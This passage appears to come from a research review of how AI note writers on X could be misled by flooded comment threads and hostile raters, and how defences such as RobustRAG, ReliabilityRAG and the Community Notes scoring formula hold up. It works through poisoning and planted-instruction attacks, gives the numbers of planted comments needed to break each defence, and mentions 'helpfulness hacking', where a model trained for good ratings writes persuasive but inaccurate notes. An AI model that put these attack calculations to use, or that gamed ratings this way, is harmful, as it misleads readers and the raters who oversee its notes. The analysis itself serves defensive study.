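Exact text matching still catches careless operators. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) used it to study Chinese-language accounts in the Japanese-language part of X. The study classed accounts as coordinated if most of their posts used wording that several accounts shared and at least one account repeated. This method works even if the accounts post at different times.

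With language models, however, attackers don't need to post exact copies. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of coordinated channels on Telegram, notes that every message in a campaign can now be a different paraphrase or translation at no extra cost. An attacker can also reuse a real person's comment, as in some of the attacks that Wei and colleagues survey. If the original is in another thread, the software will find no duplicate to merge.

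*GuardRAG* (2026) removes duplicate passages, groups the rest by meaning and discards whole groups that look suspicious. In tests with six language models, this reduced the success of several poisoning attacks on question answering. But a few planted passages may not form a recognisable group, and honest passages that closely agree can look like a coordinated attack. A similar filter stopped only some of the attacks in the Fact2Fiction experiments.

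Nobody appears to have tested merging in a comment-to-note pipeline. Even if merging worked perfectly, an attacker could avoid it by giving each account a different piece of false evidence.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

Coordinated accounts may be detectable from their behaviour. A common method connects accounts in a network when they act in unexpectedly similar ways, such as by sharing the same links or posting at nearly the same time, and flags tightly connected clusters as suspicious. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) combines timing with several kinds of shared behaviour, because accounts that avoid one similarity may still show another.

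Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, came closest to testing a flooded comment thread. Using data from influence operations on Twitter, they trained one classifier to recognise tweets that had attracted coordinated replies and a second to identify which of the replying accounts took part in the attack. Both were random forests (which combine the results of many decision trees) trained on the accounts' behaviour and network connections.

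The first classifier had an AUC of 0.88 and the second 0.97. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

An AUC doesn't show how many attackers a platform would catch at an acceptable false alarm rate. For a rough idea, suppose the scores of attackers and honest accounts follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.97, the classifier could then catch about 63% of the attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest accounts. An attacker who needed 27 planted comments to match the honest ones on an average post would now need just over 70, each from a different account, so a flood would be harder but still possible.

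Newer campaigns may also be harder to detect. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), coordinated accounts now adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of real communities. *TeleTwin* cites an experiment called BotSim, in which bot detectors trained on older data were less accurate on a simulated botnet run by language models.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random sampling often inflates scores on bot-detection benchmarks. If researchers divide accounts at random, members of the same campaign can end up in both the training and test data. The review recommends testing detectors on data that is newer than their training data or comes from a different platform.

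Some detectors therefore combine text with behaviour. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, which looks for spam reviews written by language models. FraudSquad adds a numerical representation of the text to a graph of how reviews are connected. According to the paper, this can identify accounts that post at the same time in a similar style, even if their wording differs. Reviews are similar to comments, but a shopping site can remove a fake review weeks later. Commenotes uses comments from a post's first two hours, so a detector would have to recognise new accounts almost immediately.

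### Weighting accounts by their record

Miller and colleagues report that X already gives each person who requests notes a helpfulness score based on how their earlier requests turned out. X uses these scores, along with other signs of demand, to sort posts into the feeds for AI note writers.

The AI note writers have records too. X sets each one's daily limit partly by its hit rate over the previous 14 days:

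hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

An AI note writer with a hit rate of 10% is allowed 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% is allowed the maximum of 500. An attacker who ran one would therefore need a good record to publish many notes.

Zhang and colleagues propose reputation scores for commenters, but no published study appears to have tested them. Commenters would be hard to score because nobody rules on whether a reply was correct. A pipeline could compare people's past comments with the notes that later appeared on the same posts, but X publishes only about 9% of notes, so most comments would have no published note to be compared with. The scores would also measure agreement with raters, which isn't quite the same as accuracy.

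Some evidence comes from web search, where a page's rank can serve as its reputation. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that drew two passages at a time from 50, favouring the higher-ranked ones, and combined the answers from 20 draws. Using the small model Mistral-7B, the system answered 72% of questions about recent news correctly when there was no attack. A planted instruction in the lowest-ranked passage made no difference, but one in the top-ranked passage reduced accuracy to 54%.

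On another set of questions, the system still performed fairly well when the attacker controlled up to 40% of the passages, but Shen and colleagues put the attacker's passages at the bottom of the ranking. With the weights from their main tests, the bottom 20 of 50 passages have less than 4% of the total weight. The attacker therefore had little influence, as a flood of comments from new accounts would under a good reputation system.

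Suppose a pipeline counted a comment from a new account with no record as one-tenth of a comment. To match 24 honest comments from established accounts, an attacker would need 240 comments from new accounts. But if half of the honest commenters were also new, the 24 honest comments would count as only 13.2, and the attacker could match them with 132. An attacker who bought 24 established accounts would avoid the penalty. An attacker could also build a good record for new accounts by posting accurate corrections on unimportant posts before the attack.

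### Checking sources before a comment counts

Zhang and colleagues also suggest favouring comments that cite evidence and using an automated search to check that evidence. A useful check would have to examine how reliable the source is and whether it supports the comment, not just whether the link opens, which X tests for new AI note writers.

*ShieldRAG* (2026) does something similar for question answering but doesn't need a link in the original passage. It treats answers from the first set of passages as candidates and searches for new evidence on each. In its example, the passages suggest three cars, Model-Y, Model-3 and Mach-E, and the second search provides the evidence for choosing Model-Y. In a comment-to-note pipeline, the software could search for evidence that a photograph was taken yesterday and, separately, for evidence that it dates from 2007.

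This would make repetition less useful, because a claim would need support from outside the thread no matter how many people had posted it. The second search could still return planted pages, though, and would help least with breaking news.

Requiring a link in every comment would remove most honest corrections. Few of the fact-checking comments that Zhang and colleagues studied linked to a known fact-checking site. Some link to other good sources, such as official statistics, so the share with usable evidence would be higher. But someone who lives beside a bridge and can see it still standing may have nothing to cite.

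### RobustRAG

Robust aggregation limits how much a small number of false passages can change the answer, without trying to identify which passages are false. Much of the later work builds on RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*.

RobustRAG divides the passages into separate groups, with one passage in each by default. A language model answers the question from each group without seeing the others. For a multiple-choice question, software then takes a majority vote.

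Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model writes the final answer from these keywords alone. Repeating a word 50 times in one planted passage adds only one to its count.

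Another version combines the groups while the model is writing. For each new token, the model computes a set of probabilities from each group, and the software adds them together. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted group can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the totals for the two leading tokens are too close, the system can use the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

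Xiang and colleagues can prove that some answers are safe from any attack of limited size. If a is the correct answer and M scores the response, a defence has a robustness of τ when

M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every response r′ that an attacker who controls k′ passages could cause. For a question with a right or wrong answer, τ = 1 means that the answer stays correct whatever those passages say. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, so it avoids the problem of defences that stop only the attacks used to test them.

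The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more than k′ passages and the honest passages support the correct answer strongly enough. Calculating it requires a set of honest passages and a known correct answer, so researchers can use the calculation to evaluate the system in advance, but an operator couldn't use it to certify a note about a new event.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages. The last column gives the system's guaranteed performance when an attacker controlled one passage. The system used voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the other tasks.

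| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers about recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers to general questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

When the researchers attacked one of the ten passages, the attack success rate was at most 15% with RobustRAG and up to 100% without it. The defence had little effect on accuracy for short answers but made the biographies worse, because keywords lose much of the explanation in a longer text. A note is shorter than a biography, but it also has to explain what is wrong with the post. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as a system with no defence.

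Yu and colleagues point out that the model still reads the raw text in each group. A planted instruction can therefore control the answer for its own group, but not the answers for other groups.

### Ten groups, with two or six under the attacker's control

Suppose a pipeline puts ten comments in ten groups and has a language model use each group separately to answer when a photograph was taken. The attacker controls two groups. For the eight honest groups, the model answers 2007 five times, 2008 once by mistake, and "I don't know" twice.

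The attacker's best choice is to support the existing mistake. Both planted comments say 2008, but the correct year, 2007, still wins by five votes to three. No other wording could change the result. In general, the vote is safe if the correct answer's lead among the honest groups is greater than the number of groups the attacker controls. Here the lead is four and the attacker controls two groups.

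Now suppose the attacker controls six groups. Even if all four honest groups give the answer 2007, the attacker can make the other six give 2015 and win the vote six to four. A better language model wouldn't help, because each group's answer would already match its comment.

A rule that keeps only well-supported claims has the same limit. Let t be the number of groups that must support a claim, h the number of honest groups that support the correct one, and e the number of honest groups that mistakenly support the attacker's. To exclude the attacker's claim and keep the correct one, the pipeline needs

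k′ + e < t ≤ h

In the first case, k′ is 2, e is 1 and h is 5, so a threshold of four or five works. In the second, no threshold can work, because it would have to be at least seven to exclude the attacker's claim and only four honest groups support the correct year. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the guarantee fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages.

The operator also has to choose the threshold without knowing how many comments are planted. With ten answers, RobustRAG's default for short answers keeps any keyword that appears in at least two of them. This filters out a keyword supported by only one planted passage, but not one supported by two.

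Xiang and colleagues consider a few planted passages realistic for web search, because an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. Comment flooding removes that limit. If 60% of the comments that pass the filter are planted, random sampling will give the attacker about six in ten groups. On a quiet post with two honest fact-checking comments, two planted ones are enough to break the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of bad passages before aggregation, which in a comment thread would mean merging duplicates or removing coordinated accounts.

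Putting several comments in each group can improve the answers, but it lowers the number of planted comments the defence can tolerate. Ten comments in groups of up to three form only four groups, so two planted comments could affect half of them.

### Later forms of aggregation

In ReliabilityRAG, a model answers the question using each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model writes the final answer from the full text of the chosen passages instead of reducing the answers to keywords.

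Shen and colleagues compared this with RobustRAG on GPT-4o-mini, using ten passages. In the attack, they planted an instruction in the lowest-ranked one.

| Method | Short answers, no attack | Short answers, attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

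Even without an attack, RobustRAG lowered the scores of generated biographies by about 20 points, while ReliabilityRAG barely lowered them. ReliabilityRAG is therefore the more promising method for writing notes.

However, its guarantee has the stricter requirement that the attacker control at most one-fifth of the passages. Within that limit, the chance of choosing only honest passages approaches 100% as the number of passages grows. With 24 honest comments, a seventh planted one would exceed the limit. If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, the guarantee would hold for any attacker share below half.

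The checker must also rarely find false contradictions between honest passages. With 24 honest passages, the proof allows such errors on only about 2% of pairs. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These results suggest that a real thread might not meet the condition, although the tests don't measure exactly this error rate. A false detail that contradicts no other passage, such as an invented name for the photographer, could also end up in the honest set.

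Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for the majority in a different way. They measure how each passage changes a separate model's internal state, remove the part of the change that all the passages share, and find the geometric median of the results. This is the point x with the smallest total distance to the passages' positions zᵢ:

c = arg minₓ Σᵢ ‖x − zᵢ‖

Unlike an average, this point stays near the main cluster if fewer than half of the points are corrupted. The system discards passages far from it and gives the model at most half of the original passages, rounded up.

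Quan and colleagues prove that this method removes every planted passage if the honest passages are in the majority, point in a similar direction and are clearly separated from the planted ones. It also worked well in their experiments against attackers who knew the method but had no access to the separate model. But if six of ten comments in a thread are planted and agree with each other, the main cluster would be false, and the system might discard the honest corrections as outliers.

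*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from overlapping groups of three passages. Its default tests used eight passages, one of them planted. The planted passage appears in 37.5% of the possible groups. With two planted passages, 64% of the groups would contain at least one, so overlapping groups can spread an attacker's influence quickly.

No published study has tested any of these systems on a pipeline that writes notes from comments. The closest test on comments is the evidence pollution study's test of the simpler vote, which helped fake-news detectors against copied comments but often made them less accurate otherwise.

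### Costs to honest commenters

GuardRAG can treat a tight group of similar passages as coordinated poison, while RAGSentinel would accept the same group as the honest consensus if it were large enough. Either treatment can be reasonable, since people often agree because something is true. Distinguishing that kind of agreement from coordination requires evidence of whether the commenters reached their conclusions independently, and the text of their comments may not provide it.

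Detection methods may therefore flag genuine crowds by mistake. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. Detection methods usually assume that real users behave with some individuality, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026). But when a famous old photograph appears in a new post, hundreds of people may give the same year and link to the same article within minutes.

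Merging comments that make the same claim would also discount genuine agreement. If ten people say 2007 and six planted accounts say 2015, merging leaves one comment on each side. The pipeline could keep a count of the accounts behind each claim, but an attacker could then raise that count by adding accounts. Removing accounts suspected of coordination before counting would help only if the detector could tell planted accounts from genuine ones.

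Thresholds can also exclude correct minority views. If only one commenter recognises a demolition from 2007, a threshold of three groups will remove the correction even when nobody is attacking. A lower threshold would admit the correction, but also any false claim from one account. On posts with few fact-checking comments, an operator might have to choose between writing no note and relying on one unknown commenter.

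Reputation weighting would reduce the influence of new accounts, including those of people who joined X because they were near an event. A pipeline could give these accounts a small weight instead of none, or let a good source make up for a missing track record. The second option seems fairer, but it depends on a source check that is hard to fool.

These problems are smaller if a defence doesn't delete comments automatically. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends sending uncertain cases to people instead of relying on fixed thresholds. A reviewer could look at a thread where many new accounts suddenly make the same claim and decide whether they are coordinated or independent. But this review would bring back some of the delay that Commenotes was meant to avoid.

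## Does human rating stop a manipulated note?

Human raters are the last check on a note before readers see it. Zhang and colleagues suggested sending Commenotes drafts through X's rating system. The system is good at blocking notes that appeal to only one political side. It is worse at blocking false notes that both sides find plausible, and hostile raters can use it to hide good notes.

### How X scores a note

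If X simply counted votes on a note, anyone with enough accounts could control the result. Jay Baxter, one of the system's designers, says in Asterisk's interview *The Making of Community Notes* that it doesn't just add up the ratings, partly because it has to resist manipulation when its code and data are public.

The algorithm instead tries to explain why each person gave each rating. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and uses a formula that Li and colleagues set out:

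predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is the global average, which reflects how often raters call notes helpful. The rater intercept iᵤ is higher for generous raters. The rater factor fᵤ represents the rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and the note factor fₙ represents the viewpoint the note appeals to. If both factors have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating for notes that suit the rater's own side. According to Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), negative rater factors go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones with right-leaning patterns.

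The note intercept iₙ measures the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

To find these values, the algorithm minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values:

Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15 (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

where r is the actual rating and r̂ the predicted one. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. When viewpoint and helpfulness could both explain a set of ratings, the algorithm therefore attributes most of the approval to viewpoint.

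Suppose raters belong to two camps with factors of +1 and −1, no rater is unusually generous or harsh, and μ is 0.17, the value the algorithm produces on X's own data. The table gives the values that minimise the formula for one note when everything else is fixed. X's software fits all the values together, so real scores would differ.

| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
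| 5 helpful from each camp | 0.82 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 5 helpful from one camp, 5 not helpful from the other | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| 10 helpful from one camp, none from the other | 0.14 | 0.69 | No |
| 1,000 helpful from one camp, none from the other | 0.14 | 0.69 | No |

Increasing the number of supporters from ten to 1,000 makes no visible difference, because the algorithm attributes five-sixths of their approval to viewpoint. An attacker therefore could not get a false note shown by using a thousand accounts that all rate like one camp. But in this simplified model, ten accounts that had built up opposing rating histories could get the note shown if nobody else rated it.

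Opposing records would also help an attacker block a note. The note in the first row has ten honest ratings. Hostile accounts from a single camp would need about 30 "not helpful" ratings to push it below 0.4, while accounts split evenly between the camps would need only eight.

### Hostile raters in a simulation

On X, nobody knows for certain which notes deserve to appear or which raters are honest. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and gave each a true value for the quantities in the formula. The simulated raters produced about 1.8 million ratings, whose mix and spread across notes matched X's data. The researchers then ran X's published code on these ratings and compared its decisions with the true values.

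The algorithm failed to publish many helpful notes even when every rater was honest. It missed 30–40% of them in the most favourable of the realistic scenarios, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in generosity. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%, which suggests that a shortage of ratings causes much of the loss.

Truong and colleagues then added hostile raters, who marked down notes that were good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters marked down every such note, the algorithm published no helpful notes. When hostile raters targeted only notes leaning one way, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to hide every helpful note in that group. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%, while other notes were unaffected. In some simulations where honest raters were polarised or chose notes by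 viewpoint, about 5% of raters could hide nine-tenths of the targeted helpful notes.

X filters out unreliable raters by ignoring anyone whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This worked while hostile raters were rare. Once indiscriminate hostile raters passed about 12% of the population, they shifted the outcomes toward their own ratings and so appeared accurate.

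These percentages refer to all raters on the platform. The dataset Truong and colleagues used had 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. Most attackers could not control nearly that many, but the simulated raters were trying to hide a whole class of notes. An attacker who cares about one post could concentrate a few accounts on it, which the simulation did not test. The AI-written notes in Li and Bakker's study had a median of 22 ratings each, and five hostile accounts would supply more than a fifth of those.

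The simulation also did not test attempts to get a false note published. Truong and colleagues report that at the point of collapse, all the published notes in the targeted group were unhelpful. This happened because helpful notes were no longer being published, while the share of unhelpful notes that got through hardly changed. The simulation is therefore evidence that raters can block corrections, but it provides little evidence on whether they can promote falsehoods.

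### Five accounts in a British election

The news site Indicator found what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts worked to remove corrective notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. Two of the five were rarely active outside the election. They often proposed notes saying that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts as unhelpful.

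An unusually high share of the targeted notes lost their helpful status, but some attempts failed, and some of the group's objections were correct. Indicator could not tell who was behind the accounts, and neither X nor the Conservative and Labour press offices replied to its questions before publication.

Some of those notes would probably have disappeared anyway, because X keeps recalculating scores after it shows a note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Notes on political posts and on posts by influential users were more likely to lose it, and the British case involved both. Ratings increased sharply once a note appeared. Raters who usually agreed with its author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more negative.

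A manipulated note can therefore lose its approval too. The larger audience it gets after approval might include someone who recognises the error and rates it down. But the note would already have appeared under the post, and the same process removes accurate notes that annoy one side.

In May 2025, X extended its software for detecting contributors who work together, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said that when its algorithm finds abnormal correlations in ratings, it stops those ratings from helping a note reach helpful status. This addresses accounts that promote a false note, but the statement does not mention ratings that push a note down, like those from the five British accounts. Social Media Today understands the update to cover both kinds of rating, by counting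 coordinated ratings as if they came from one user.

Truong and colleagues used a version of X's code from June 2025, after the update. They describe the scoring formula and the filter for unreliable raters but not the coordination checks, so it is unclear how much the update would have changed their results.

### The Community Writer's own checks

X's Community Writer rejects many of its own drafts before raters see them. In June 2026, it submitted notes on 28% of the posts it had drafted notes for in its smallest feed, and on 12% in its largest. It also deletes submitted notes that seem likely to fail. Miller and colleagues designed these checks to save raters' time. They report no tests of the checks under attack, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from how the checks work.

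| Check | What it does | Effect on a manipulated draft | Effect of hostile raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness Rejector | A customised Grok model, which can search the web, predicts whether raters will find the note helpful | Might find contrary evidence, or the same planted page | None directly |
| Recent Context Rejector | Compares the draft with 100 recent successful notes and 100 that failed or were deleted | Stops repeated mistakes but not a new falsehood | Could block good notes that resemble ones they got deleted |
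| Screenshot Rejector | Compares images or video in the post with the cited pages | Stops irrelevant links, but an attacker's page could copy the image | None directly |
| Revision Rejector | Checks whether a second note on a post improves on the first | Might accept planted evidence as an improvement | None directly |
| Deletion Model | Uses early ratings to predict whether a note will fail | Removes it if the first raters recognise the problem | Could remove a good note |

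The Screenshot Rejector is probably the most useful of these against false claims that footage is old. If a note says a picture is out of context, the Rejector requires the cited page to contain exactly the same picture. In the bridge example, an attacker trying to pass off a new photograph as one from 2007 could not just link to an article about a demolition that year. They would have to publish a page with the new photograph and a false date, and get the Community Writer to find it.

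Miller and colleagues customised the Helpfulness Rejector to predict raters' opinions, so a false draft that would please raters counts as a good one. The rejector runs five times on each draft, which reduces random errors but may not help if the same planted evidence turns up in every run.

Once a note has three ratings, the Deletion Model checks for new ratings every 60 seconds. It uses the raters' viewpoints and the reasons they chose, such as poor sources or missing key points. If the first three raters were hostile accounts with different viewpoints, their ratings might look like broad disapproval and get a correct note deleted.

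Those deletions could also affect later notes. The Recent Context Rejector uses recently deleted notes as examples of failure, so if hostile raters got several good notes about one claim deleted, it might reject the next draft making the same point. Miller and colleagues limit this risk by telling the model to reject only drafts that match specific patterns in the earlier failures. The Community Writer also tries to write a better note one hour and three hours after submitting one that has not yet been approved, which may give it another chance.

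Hostile raters could slow down other AI note writers too. X cuts a writer's limit to five notes a day if raters found at least three of its last five decided notes unhelpful, and to two a day if they found at least eight of the last ten unhelpful. The rule would limit a writer that an attacker had taken over, but a group could also trigger it by rating down a few good notes. The Community Writer is less exposed because it deletes many failing notes before they receive a verdict.

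### How raters treat AI-written notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It is a useful comparison for Commenotes because it reads comments. It prompts Grok to fetch the thread and top comments, find out whether people are treating the post as a joke, and look for leads to check. Grok then searches the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini decides whether the post needs a note and, if so, writes it.

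The writer proposed 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, these notes received 108,169 ratings. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were of each kind.

| Raters | AI notes, helpful | Human notes, helpful | AI notes, not helpful | Human notes, not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
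| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, yet X showed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, and the scoring formula keeps a note's score low when few people have rated it. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed about 28% of the AI notes and 27% of the human ones.

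R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026) found a larger advantage for AI across the whole platform. Between September 2025 and March 2026, raters approved 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones. Among notes that received a verdict either way, they approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. These figures do not compare notes on the same posts, and AI note writers receive posts that users have already flagged, which could explain part of the difference. AI writers wrote only 7.4% of all notes in that period, before the Community Writer reached its current scale.

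Neither study measured whether the notes were true. According to the R Street Institute, raters praised AI notes for being direct, well sourced and neutral in tone. A language model misled by a planted comment or page can write a false note in the same style, and that note would have the same advantages with raters. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn of a related problem they call "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to win good ratings may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes.

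Raters stop some errors. CJR found that they kept AI-written notes from appearing when the notes called Donald Trump a "private citizen" or assumed that his presidency had ended in 2021. Miller and colleagues also cite a study by Allen and colleagues, which found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Approval and accuracy can therefore go together, at least on a subject with many authoritative sources and no known attack. But a false date for a photograph of a bridge is harder to catch than an error about who is president, because few people can tell when the photograph was taken. A rater would have to open the source and perhaps search for the original picture.

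### What raters cannot fix

Raters can only judge proposed notes, so they have nothing to rate if planted comments lead an AI note writer to treat a post as needing no correction. Li and Bakker's writer might be vulnerable to this because it uses comments partly to check whether a post is satire. A group of accounts could reply to a false post as if it were an obvious joke. Nobody has tested this, and the writer also checks the account that posted it for signs of parody.

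People can still write the missing note. Miller and colleagues found that 30% of posts with an approved note had no AI-written proposal. But a late note may not get enough ratings, since 54% of the notes still without a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than the ten a note generally needs.

Raters would also struggle to notice an omission, as in the draft that only calls the date of the bridge photograph unclear. They can mark the draft as missing key points only if they already know about the demolition or have found the reply that mentions it. Some may approve the vague note because it seems better than none.

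A draft can also do harm without being approved, as a false AI-written note about MSNBC's Boston protest video did in October 2025. The note claimed that the video was old and linked to three pages about protests in 2017, but none of them supported the claim (The Alaska Current, 2025, quoting BBC Verify). The Screenshot Rejector that the Community Writer now uses would probably have blocked the note, because it would have required the cited pages to show the same footage.

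The screenshot that spread on X included the label "Not shown on X. Needs ratings", according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025). People still presented the note as proof that MSNBC had committed fraud. PolitiFact (2025) confirmed that the video was real and that five local television stations had shown similar footage of the rally.

Grok repeated the false date to users, apparently because it had read the unapproved note. A language model can therefore use a draft as evidence even if human raters don't approve it. The Community Writer might do the same when it searches X. The AI note writer eventually corrected itself and posted a screenshot of the incorrect note. An attacker who got a false draft proposed could post a screenshot of it before anyone had rated it.
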